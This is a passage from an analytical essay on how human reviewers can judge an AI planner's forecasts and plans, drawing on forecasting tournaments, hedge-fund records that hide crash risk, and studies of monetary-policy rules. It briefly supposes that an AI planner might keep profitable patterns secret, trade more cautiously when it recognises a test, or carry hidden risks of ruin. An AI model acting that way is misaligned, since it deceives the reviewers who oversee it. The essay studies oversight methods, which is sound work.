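Kickstarter campaigns last 60 days at most, so the results came within weeks. They also measured only the money pledged. A project can raise a lot of money and never deliver its product, and a company can do badly on Kickstarter and succeed later. Predicting these results is very different from planning a ten-year strategy, as Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive does. A reviewer can still judge whether raising the most money is the right goal, which the test did not measure.

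### Does the advantage last at longer lead times?

The contests above cannot answer this, because they cover short lead times. The spring questions on Metaculus opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May. Cassi's ForecastBench entry is labelled 10 May 2026, which suggests its July ranking reflects events over about ten weeks at most. The superforecasters' forecasts had had two years to resolve by then, so the comparison may also mix lead times. Dataset questions require forecasts for up to eight future dates, so the benchmark could eventually show how people and AI compare at each one, but the published rankings combine them.

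Tetlock's research offers the best evidence on human forecasting. In his long study of political experts, published in 2005, accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead. He and his colleagues later scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The lead time at which expertise stops helping therefore depends on the subject. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found few lessons in older forecasts of ten years or more, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge.

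Simple averages can make the far future look easier to predict. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, forecasts for more than five years ahead had an average Brier score of 0.140, compared with 0.162 for those under a year (lower is better). A likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future, including many about dramatic events that seldom happen, and forecasting a low probability for such events usually earns a good score.

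A second distortion comes from questions that resolve early. Suppose a website asks in 2024 whether various treaties will be signed by 2030. If a treaty is signed in 2025, its question resolves as "yes" immediately. If a treaty is never signed, its question stays open until 2030. Anyone who studies the resolved questions in 2026 will therefore see only the treaties that were signed early, and will conclude that forecasters gave them too little chance. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found 35 such events among 2,018 on Metaculus, enough to visibly change the measured accuracy of the site's probabilities. A fair test of AI at long lead times would have to use only questions whose scheduled date has passed.

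The AI advantage could shrink or grow with lead time. Barak and Edelman argue that a rule of thumb eventually does about as well as a sophisticated forecast, which suggests that the advantage shrinks. For world events, the rule of thumb is usually the base rate, or how often such events happen in general. But finding the right base rate can take a lot of work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long. If he is right, AI systems could keep their lead on long-range questions where base rates are hard to find.

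*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, but says nobody knows where it lies. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects the next year or two to show whether AI forecasters level off slightly above the best people or go far beyond them. Levelling off would support the claim that a limit on prediction constrains both the planner and the reviewer, at least at the lead times that forecasting contests cover.

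### Forecasting what a plan will do

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, whereas a reviewer needs to know what will happen if she approves the plan. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. If so, the planner's forecasts may be least reliable on the questions its plans most depend on.

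A correct conditional forecast can also lead to bad decisions. Firms often cut prices when demand is already weak, so a forecaster may rightly say that sales will probably be low in a year when a firm cuts its prices. But that doesn't show that the cut lowers sales. Finding that out requires comparing two futures that differ only in the price. AI systems could approximate this by working through many combinations of conditions, which would exhaust a human forecaster, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works.

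In the real world, no one can observe what happens both with and without a plan. The institute is therefore using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then measure how much worse AI systems are at judging the effects of decisions than at ordinary forecasting, though the difference may not be the same size outside the game.

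### Judging a forecast before the event

A reviewer cannot calculate a Brier score until the event has happened or failed to happen, but she can look for contradictions in what the planner says now. Probabilities have to obey several rules:

- The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must the chances of all the possible winners of an election.
- An event cannot be more likely by June than by December of the same year.
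- The chance that two events both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first.
- A plan's overall chance of success must equal its chance of success in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

A reviewer can ask an AI planner such questions hundreds of times, separately and in different words. Doing this with a human expert would be slow, and the expert would remember the earlier answers.

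Suppose the planner gives a product a 70% chance of reaching its sales target and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of missing it. The two Brier scores total 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 if the product reaches the target, and 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 if it does not. Subtracting five points from each forecast gives 65% and 35%, whose totals are 0.245 and 0.845. The corrected total is lower, and so better, by 0.005 in either case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set scores better in every possible outcome. A contradiction therefore shows, before the outcome is known, that the forecasts could be better.

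These checks find some known faults of AI forecasters. De Neufville says that AI agents still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that language models' accuracy depends on what people ask and how they ask it. It lists three faults. One is definition drift, in which a model answers a slightly different question, and asking the same thing in several ways may reveal it. The other two, giving too much weight to rumours and to recent news, need not produce a contradiction, so these checks can miss them.

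A reviewer can also check how much a planner's forecasts move over time. If a forecaster starts at 30% and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. For a forecast that moves between 30% and 50% ten times, they add up to 0.4. A forecast on one question may move that much for good reasons, but a planner whose forecasts regularly do so is overreacting to news. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets overreacted by swinging towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while superforecasters barely moved and proved right. The reviewer can apply this check to questions that are still open, since the squared changes so far should not regularly add up to more than the expected average.

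Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. If the planner gives a venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure when the best estimate of success is 30%, the forecasts add up to 100%, but their expected total score is 0.5 worse than it could be. That is a hundred times the certain loss in the sales example. A planner that calculates every probability from a single model of the world will pass all the consistency checks, however wrong the model is. Software can also adjust inconsistent answers until they agree. As planners improve, the checks will probably find fewer errors, and passing them will be weaker evidence that a forecast is good.

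Independent forecasters can catch some of the errors that remain, unless everyone shares them. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. A reviewer who had compared a planner's forecast with those of the best people and rival systems would have been reassured by their agreement, even though they shared the same error.

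The reviewer can also read the planner's reasons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' explanations. Many of the facts in these explanations are easy to check. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents, and a translator could confirm them in an hour. Judging whether the system chose the right comparison is harder. A venture may look promising compared with other software firms but hopeless compared with other firms that sell to hospitals, and the reviewer needs some knowledge of the business to choose between these comparisons.

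The reviewer can also ask for forecasts that resolve soon. A planner that expects a venture to be profitable in five years should be able to forecast how many customers will sign up in three months, how many of them will renew within a year and what a competitor will charge by then. She can stop funding the venture early if these forecasts fail. Their success would show that the planner forecasts well a few months ahead, but nobody has yet measured how well that skill predicts accuracy at five years.

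## Trading: forecasts that wear out and records that mislead

Using a trading forecast means buying or selling, which moves the price, whereas most tournament questions would turn out the same way if nobody had forecast them. Suppose a share costs $100 and a planner works out that it will be worth $110 in a month. If nobody else knows, the planner can buy slowly and keep most of the $10. If several rivals work it out on the same day, they bid against one another until the price is close to $110 and little profit is left, even though the forecast was right. How long a trading forecast stays useful therefore depends on how soon others act on it, as well as on how fast errors grow.

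### How quickly others catch up

Finance researchers regularly publish patterns that seem to predict share returns, and anyone can then trade on them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such patterns from 80 studies. For most patterns, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They compared returns during the years the original study covered, between those years and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

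The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the years originally studied. Returns were 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Researchers who try many patterns will find some that worked by chance, and the 26% drop is an upper limit on that effect. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. After publication, trading in the affected shares rose, as did bets against the shares predicted to do poorly. Returns also fell more for the predictors that had looked most profitable.

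Returns of about 0.25% a month remained after publication, or 3% a year before trading costs. More remained for shares that were hard to trade or risky to hold, which suggests that investors stop copying a strategy when it is no longer profitable. Returns stayed near their pre-publication level for two years and fell further in the third, although McLean and Pontiff warn that the year-by-year figures are imprecise.

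A reviewer can use the first drop as a rough discount. If a planner finds a pattern in old prices, future profits from it may be about a quarter lower than past ones, even if nobody copies it. The second drop gives the planner a reason to keep the pattern secret, which makes its plan harder to review.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

A forecast can lose its value to traders and still be accurate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid public forecasts, because people would act on them and change the result. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can account for people's reactions and still come true.

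Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument in *Performative Prediction* with a reaction function R, which gives the outcome that follows each forecast. A forecast p comes true if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. For example, if farmers respond to a published wheat price forecast p by planting enough to make the actual price 150 − 0.5p, a forecast of 100 comes true because 150 − 50 = 100.

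At least one such forecast exists if outcomes stay within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument uses a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side. The graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

To find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react. If she expects 150 − 0.5p but the farmers' true response is 150 − 0.8p, she publishes 100 and the price turns out to be 70. She could instead learn by trial, using each year's actual price as the next year's forecast. If the true response is 150 − 0.5p, a forecast of 120 leads to prices of 90, 105 and 97.5, which close in on 100. If it is 250 − 1.5p, the same forecast leads to 70 and then 145, and the swings keep growing.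 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar condition for machine-learning models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced. Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if people react weakly enough.

Critics have questioned whether real reactions are continuous, since depositors may ignore a bank's troubles until they suddenly all run. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the view that the 1954 results rarely apply for this reason. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on very narrow data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

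In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo removed the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. He proved that an algorithm can learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, across many groups of cases, just by observing how people react. But he proved that such forecasts may also explain none of the variation in outcomes.

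An accurate forecast may still be a bad one to publish. Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of failure frightens a bank's depositors so much that the bank does fail half the time, while announcing 5% keeps them calm and it fails 5% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a reviewer who checked only accuracy would accept either, although the planner's choice between them greatly affects the bank's chance of failing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering, as distinct from learning.

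Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is announced. Suppose announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.28 + 0.3p. Announcing 40% is accurate and earns an expected Brier score of 0.240. Announcing 30% lowers the true probability to 37% and earns 0.238, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The forecaster gains by making the event less likely and therefore easier to predict.

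A forecast at a fixed point stays true when people believe it, but a trader can no longer profit from it once they do. In the opening example, $110 is a fixed point because the share reaches that price when everyone believes the forecast. The 1954 results are therefore compatible with McLean and Pontiff's findings. Being right is enough for a government that publishes a harvest forecast, but a trader must also have the forecast before others believe it.

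### Can a planner model its rivals?

A superhuman planner might try to predict how its rivals will adapt. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a paper from June, argue that this does not escape the limit, for three reasons:

- The planner's arrival creates situations that have never occurred, so no historical data show how others will respond.
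- Others who know that the planner is predicting them will adapt to the prediction.
- The number of possible combinations of beliefs, goals and rules grows too quickly to model. Treating the other participants as fixed makes the problem manageable but assumes away their adaptation.

They also describe a "self-undermining" condition. Changing the planner's strategy affects its results directly, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, and indirectly, by causing others to adapt. If the indirect loss exceeds the direct gain, a strategy that does better on past data does worse in use. Their proof sketch assumes that others' adaptations hurt the planner and are strong enough, so the condition does not hold everywhere. In McLean and Pontiff's data, about two-fifths of the original returns remained even after years of adaptation.

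Perdomo's result seems to conflict with the first reason, because the forecaster learns the reaction to its forecasts by observing it, but Perdomo assumes that the rule linking forecasts to outcomes stays the same during this learning. The assumption is plausible for patients responding to a predicted risk of heart disease, but much less plausible for rival trading firms, which are also learning. Economists call a related problem in judging policies the Lucas critique.

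### AI systems trading real money

The closest thing to an independent test of AI in finance measures forecasts rather than profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen's bot beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a finance tournament on Metaculus. Entrants pay no trading costs and don't need to find anyone to take the other side of a bet.

The evidence about profits consists of company claims. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on events. The company FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one designed to gain or lose about the same whether the market rises or falls. The Astral Codex Ten essay accepted both claims but said the second could be luck.

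If the Kalshi figure is right, the money doubled nearly 16 times, or about once every 13 days, so the AI must have mostly made bets that settled or could be sold within days or weeks. Much of its advantage may also have come from speed and diligence. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced bet that can take only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can repeat that work across hundreds of markets a week.

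The founder did not expect to repeat the result. He said that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that people with similar systems were starting to compete for it. By his account, copying began to erode his edge within months, compared with years for the academic predictors. These systems are too new for anyone to show that they beat markets over five or ten years.

### A simple rule with a fine record

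Some trading strategies need no forecast of the market's direction and make money in most months. The four-step argument implies that people should find such plans easier to judge. Lo (2001) tests this kind of judgement in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* with an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, whose results he calculated from actual market prices between 1992 and 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 share index |
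|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. The fund's ratio was twice the index's. The fund lost 32% over August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%.

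The fund's only strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500 every month. The buyer of a put pays a fee now and receives money later if the index ends below a set level, here about 7% below its value at the time of sale. The fund was selling insurance against a crash. It kept the fees when no crash came and would owe enormous sums if one did.

The positions Lo lists for December 1991 show how large the risk was. The fund had $10 million and sold 2,300 contracts for about $1.06 million in fees. The index stood at 387, and the fund would owe $100 per contract for every point the index ended below 360. A fall to 312 by March, about 19%, would have used up the fees and the $10 million. After the fund sold more contracts in January, a fall of about 17% would have done the same. The index had dropped about 20% in a single day in October 1987.

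The rule can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who understands options can see its danger. A reviewer who knew only the monthly results would see a fund that made money in rising, flat and gently falling markets, and might call it robust. But the 1990s happened to have no crash large enough to ruin the fund. A planner that knew what it had sold would know about this risk, which the reviewer would miss.

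### What a record can prove

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a manager called Oz who has no investment skill. He starts a fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10%. He sells 111 contracts for $100,000 each. Each pays its buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into government bonds that pay 4%.

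Oz has a 90% chance of owing nothing, in which case the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise he pays out $111 million and his investors have $4.5 million left. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Oz charges a common hedge fund fee of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the return above the benchmark. He can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years, whether or not the fund crashes.

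Foster and Young prove that the trick works for any record. If a fund has grown x times as much as its benchmark, a manager without skill can produce the same returns, year by year, with probability 1/x. A higher probability would raise his expected growth relative to the benchmark above 1, which is impossible without skill. We can use this formula to judge how strongly some of the records above support a claim of skill.

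| Record | Growth relative to the benchmark | Chance that an unskilled manager could match it |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's claim to be 25% ahead of the stock market | 1.25 times | 80% |
| Oz's fund after five good years | 1.69 times | 59% |
| Capital Decimation Partners against the S&P 500 | 6 times | 17% |
| Preseen's claim to have turned $35 into $2 million (benchmark: holding cash) | 57,000 times | 0.002% |

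Preseen's record would be strong evidence of skill if an observer had picked the company in advance, but much weaker evidence if it was the luckiest of many thousands of account holders. Records like the other three are easy to imitate. To push the chance that an unskilled manager could fake its record below 5%, a fund must grow 20 times as much as its benchmark, which takes 31 years if it beats the benchmark by 10% a year. Judging skill by results takes a very long time, as it does in poker, and in trading someone may also be faking the results.

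Choosing among many candidates makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 100 managers can reliably earn what Oz earns in a good year, and the other 90 copy his method. After five years, about 53 of the imitators still have perfect records, so an investor who picks at random among managers with perfect records has only a 16% chance of finding a skilled one. The same could happen with AI planners if a firm trained many and kept those with the best results. Those planners might carry hidden risks of ruin that neither they nor their developers intended.

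Changing how managers are paid helps less than one might expect. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that neither postponing bonuses nor clawing back pay after later losses ends the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. They also conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015), Makarov and Plantin address the narrower problem of skilled managers who take hidden risks to look even better. They propose long-term contracts that adjust payment dates to the manager's cumulative results.

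### Limits, stress tests and disclosure

Because past results are such weak evidence, a reviewer has to examine what the planner holds and what it could lose. A stress test recalculates a portfolio's value under an imagined event. Testing a 20% fall in the index would have exposed the risk in Capital Decimation Partners at once, because such a fall wipes out the fund. But a stress test covers only the events the reviewer chooses. A reviewer who tested Oz's fund only against market crashes could miss the danger, because his fund has to pay out on its contracts when the market rises sharply.

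A test of one fund also leaves out what other funds do. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues describe how a fund that has to sell hard-to-trade investments quickly pushes down their prices and adds to its own losses, and how this can happen to many funds at once. Past correlations may not reveal this risk. In Lo's model of a rare crisis that hits all funds together, the correlation between two funds is below 0.01 over all periods but about 0.9 during the crisis. The reviewer can look for milder signs by comparing a fund's returns in rising and falling markets. Lo found that an index of hedge funds investing in emerging-market shares gained 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 and lost 1.49% for each 1% fall.

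Position limits cap the damage from events that nobody thought to test. Suppose a reviewer had allowed Capital Decimation Partners to lose at most $2 million if the index fell by 30%. In December 1991 it could then have sold about 235 contracts instead of 2,300, and the fees would have been 1.1% of its capital instead of 10.6%. Most of its return was payment for the risk of ruin. A planner with real foresight might keep more of its profit under such a limit, so the drop in profit gives the reviewer some evidence of whether the planner has foresight. The limit has to apply to possible losses, because a ban on borrowing would not have stopped Oz, who borrowed nothing.

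Statistical limits based on past returns are weaker. Many firms use Value-at-Risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only, say, 5% of the time. Lo points out that measuring a 5% yearly risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data. Assuming returns follow a bell curve reduces the data needed but underestimates the risk of rare disasters.

Full disclosure of holdings would reveal the contracts that Oz and Capital Decimation Partners had sold. Lo's second imaginary fund shows how a planner could hide the same risk even with full disclosure. It holds 500 ordinary investments and no options. In one of them, it held 5,850 shares when the price was $40.25, 33,013 when the price fell to $36.50, and 5,843 when the price recovered. These trades copy the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put on ten million shares with a strike price of $25, but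 they look like sensible bargain-hunting. If the price fell to $15 by the end of the two-year term, the fund would lose roughly $100 million on a holding that had started at about $280,000.

To catch this, the reviewer needs the trading rule as well as the holdings, so that she can run it on invented price histories, including long falls. This would be easier with a copy of an AI planner than with a human manager, who would know it was a test and could not repeat it thousands of times. But the planner might also recognise that the prices were invented and trade more cautiously than it would with real money.

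Disclosing the rule brings back the problem of copying, since anyone who sees a profitable rule can trade on it. Managers guard their strategies for this reason, and Lo wanted to show risks without revealing the strategies. One way to do this is for the planner to report what it would lose under a long list of events chosen by the reviewer, such as a 20% fall in share prices over a month or a sudden rise in interest rates. When one of the milder events occurs, the reviewer can check the planner's answer against the fund's actual gains and losses.

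## Interest rates: simple rules against optimal plans

Unlike a trader, who soon loses the profit from a published rule because others copy it, a central bank may do better if everyone knows its rule, because it wants to influence what people do. Economists have therefore spent decades writing short rules for setting interest rates and comparing them with the best plan a computer can find. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether a readable rule that reacts to new data can replace planning far ahead.

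### The Taylor rule

A central bank such as the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a short-term interest rate. Raising it makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and prices rise more slowly. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule for choosing the rate:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap + neutral real rate.

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above its trend, and is negative when output is below trend. The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Suppose inflation is 3%, output is 1% above trend, and the inflation target and the neutral real rate are both 2%. The rule then gives an interest rate of 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6%.

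If inflation then rises to 4%, the rule prescribes 7.5%. The interest rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and spending slows. According to the Cato Institute (2024), an American think tank, Taylor found that his rule closely matched the rates the Fed had set. Taylor (2021) describes it as a simple rule designed for a complex world. It is a feedback plan that needs no forecast, and anyone with the four inputs can apply it.

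### When people react to the policy

Testing a rule is harder than applying it, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. A model fitted to past data can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to choose a new policy. For example, firms may have hired more people in the past whenever prices rose quickly, and a central bank might conclude that it can reduce unemployment by allowing 5% inflation. But the pattern may have held only because inflation surprised workers, so their wages fell behind prices and they became cheaper to hire. Once workers expect 5% inflation, they ask for larger pay rises, and the extra hiring disappears while the inflation remains. The economist Robert Lucas set out this problem, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976.

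Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) point out in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* that older economic models are particularly prone to this error. They used models in which households and firms understand the central bank's rule and form their expectations accordingly, so a new rule changes behaviour in the model. Even so, they doubted that numbers estimated from past data would hold under very different policies. Partly for this reason, they considered only rules that kept interest rates fairly steady.

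A superhuman planner has the same difficulty. It might still understand people better than economists do, but the reviewer cannot confirm this by checking its model against history. The record is less useful for judging a plan the further that plan departs from past policy.

### How strongly to act

Even a policymaker who knows which way an action works may not know how strong its effect will be. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed how this should change the action. Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by y. An action of size x raises it by x times an uncertain effect, which has mean b and variance v. The expected squared miss is

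(bx − y)² + vx².

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the spread of possible results, which grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2b(bx − y) + 2vx = 0, and so the best action is

x = by/(b² + v).

If the bank knew the effect exactly, v would be zero and the best action would be y/b. With b = 1, raising v from zero to 0.25 lowers the best action from y to 0.8y. At v = 0.25, the expected squared miss is 0.20y² for the smaller action and 0.25y² for the full one.

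Other kinds of uncertainty leave the best action unchanged. A random shock to output, for example, adds the same amount to the expected squared miss whatever the bank does. The economist Alan Blinder called Brainard's result the "Brainard conservatism principle", according to *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper. Central bankers have used it to argue for gradual changes. *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) applied the reasoning to the Fed's situation at the time.

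Brainard's formula also shows why a planner and a reviewer may disagree about a plan even when they share a goal. Suppose the planner has a better estimate of the effect, with a variance of 0.01. Its best action is 99% of the full one, while a reviewer whose variance is 0.25 would choose 80%. She cannot tell from the proposal whether the planner knows more than she does or is overconfident. If she holds it to 80% and its confidence is justified, the expected squared miss rises by about 0.037y². If she approves 99% and its confidence is unfounded, the miss rises by about 0.045y². She should therefore approve the larger action only if she thinks the probability that the planner's confidence is justified is above about 55%.

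Uncertainty does not always call for caution. Suppose inflation is one point above its target, and the bank can remove a share x of the excess at a cost of x² in lost output. By next year the remaining excess has multiplied by an uncertain factor with mean 1 and variance v. The expected cost is

(1 + v)(1 − x)² + x²,

and the best x is (1 + v)/(2 + v). With no uncertainty the bank should remove 50% of the excess. With v = 0.25 it should remove 56%, because inflation that it leaves alone might grow. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), which used a small model of the Australian economy, likewise found that allowing for uncertainty can justify more active policy. A bank may also act more strongly in order to learn how strong its effect is. So a reviewer who insists on caution in every uncertain situation will sometimes reject the safer plan.

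### Testing rules in rival models

Nobody knows which model of the economy is right, so economists test whether a rule that does well in one model also does well in others. In 1998 Levin, Wieland and Williams compared simple rules with complicated ones in four models of the US economy. Each simple rule had three adjustable numbers, which set its response to inflation, to the output gap and to the previous quarter's interest rate. In one model, a rule with eight numbers did almost no better than the simple rules. In another, a rule with twelve did slightly better. But the twelve-number rules did much worse than the best simple rules in a third model, Taylor's own.

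All four models assumed that people know the central bank's rule and look ahead. The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the simple rules might have done well only because the models were so alike. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, met this objection by choosing three very different models:

- In the forward-looking model, spending and prices depend on what people expect to happen, and past inflation has no momentum of its own.
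- In the backward-looking model, people expect inflation to continue as it has been, and interest rates have their largest effect only after several years.
- The mixed model has some of both.

They measured a policy's loss as a weighted sum of how much inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate vary. For each model they found the optimal plan and the best simple rule, then tried both in the other two models. The table shows the results when inflation and the output gap get equal weight and changes in the interest rate get half as much. Each figure is the percentage by which the loss exceeds the smallest possible loss in that model.

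| Policy | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan for the forward-looking model | 0 | 84 | Unstable |
| Simple rule for the forward-looking model | 4 | 48 | Unstable |
| Optimal plan for the mixed model | 144 | 0 | 68 |
| Simple rule for the mixed model | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Optimal plan for the backward-looking model | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| Simple rule for the backward-looking model | 50 | 32 | 1 |
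| Simple rule for all three models | 26 | 15 | 12 |

For comparison, the US economy's loss on the same measure was about 125% higher in the 1970s, when inflation was high, than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams regard losses of 25% or even 50% as satisfactory and losses far above 100% as unacceptable.

Each simple rule came within 10% of the optimal plan in its own model, but simplicity did not make the rules robust. The simple rule for the mixed model did far worse than that model's optimal plan when both were applied to the backward-looking model. The rule in the last row did well because Levin and Williams chose its three numbers to minimise the average loss across all three models. Adding three more numbers to that rule barely improved it, because extra detail helps a rule fit the peculiarities of one model, and these differ between models.

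The instability arises because the rules for the forward-looking model respond so strongly to past interest rates. Such a rule multiplies last quarter's rate by about 1.5, so an increase leads to further increases unless inflation or output falls. In the forward-looking model, people foresee those increases and cut spending at once, so the bank barely has to raise rates. In the backward-looking model, nobody foresees them, so the bank keeps raising rates while it waits for an effect. It then overshoots, and each swing is larger than the last.

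The table also shows roughly how much a planner's superior knowledge could help here. If the planner knows that the forward-looking model is correct but reviewers insist on the simple rule for all three models, the loss rises by 26%. If the planner is wrong and reviewers follow its optimal plan, the loss rises by 84% or the economy becomes unstable. Reviewers who cannot tell which model is right therefore have good reason to choose the simple rule. A planner with a model better than all three might offer a larger gain, but its reviewers would have even less evidence for trusting the new model.

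Levin and Williams mention an interpretation by the economist Patrick Minford that suits a committee of reviewers. Each member believes in a different model, and a robust rule is one that all of them can accept even though it is nobody's favourite. The members can disagree about how the economy works, but they must want roughly the same things, and the compromise works only for some goals. When only inflation and steady interest rates mattered, the best compromise had an average loss 57–75% above the minimum. In that case, the best rule in the forward-looking model barely responded to the output gap, while the best rule in the backward-looking model responded strongly.

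The choice of rule also depends on what "robust" means. Levin and Williams tried a rule that minimised the largest loss across the models instead of the average loss. Even the best policy for the mixed model gives high losses, so this method produced a rule tailored to that model. In the case shown in the table, the rule's loss in the backward-looking model was 89% above the minimum, compared with 12% for the rule that minimised the average.

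Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found that a simple rule aimed only at stabilising wage growth performed nearly as well as the optimal policy. The rule still performed well when they varied the model's parameters, but the details of the optimal policy depended heavily on how the model described wage contracts.

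### Why longer forecasts help so little

Interest rates take a long time to affect the economy, which seems to favour planners that forecast well. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2001) studies four detailed models of the US economy and a small forward-looking one. In the detailed models, inflation responds most strongly three to nine quarters after a change in the interest rate. A rule that responds to forecast inflation could act before the inflation arrives.

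The gain from forecasting was small. Replacing current figures with forecasts reduced the loss by at most 10%, except in one case where it fell by 20%. For rules that used forecasts of average inflation over a year, the best lead time in the detailed models was at most four quarters. This agrees with the finding in the pinball section that short forecasts provide most of the value to someone who can keep adjusting.

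Relying on long forecasts could even do harm. If people expect inflation to jump now and fade within four years, a central bank that responds only to the forecast for the fourth year leaves its interest rate unchanged. Higher inflation then makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more and prices rise as they expected. The economy now has several possible paths, and beliefs alone can decide which one it takes. Because of this reflexivity, the plan fails even if every forecast is correct. Of ten forecast-based rules that other researchers had proposed, eight allowed several paths in at least one of the five models.

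The rule recommended by the three economists changes the interest rate each quarter by 0.4 times the difference between forecast inflation a year ahead and the target, plus 0.4 times the current output gap. When output mattered a third as much as inflation, or equally, the rule's loss was at most 20% higher than that of the best simple rule for each model. When output mattered three times as much, the loss was up to 48% higher.

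They also tested what happens when the bank forecasts with the wrong model. The loss was usually higher than with correct forecasts, but never more than 45% above the loss under the best rule without forecasts. A reviewer who approves a rule of this kind therefore does not need the planner's forecasts to be very good.

### Compliance and merit

A legislator reviewing a central bank can ask whether the bank followed its rule or whether the rule is a good one. Checking compliance takes only arithmetic. In the earlier example, she calculates the rule's rate, 6%, and compares it with the rate the bank set.

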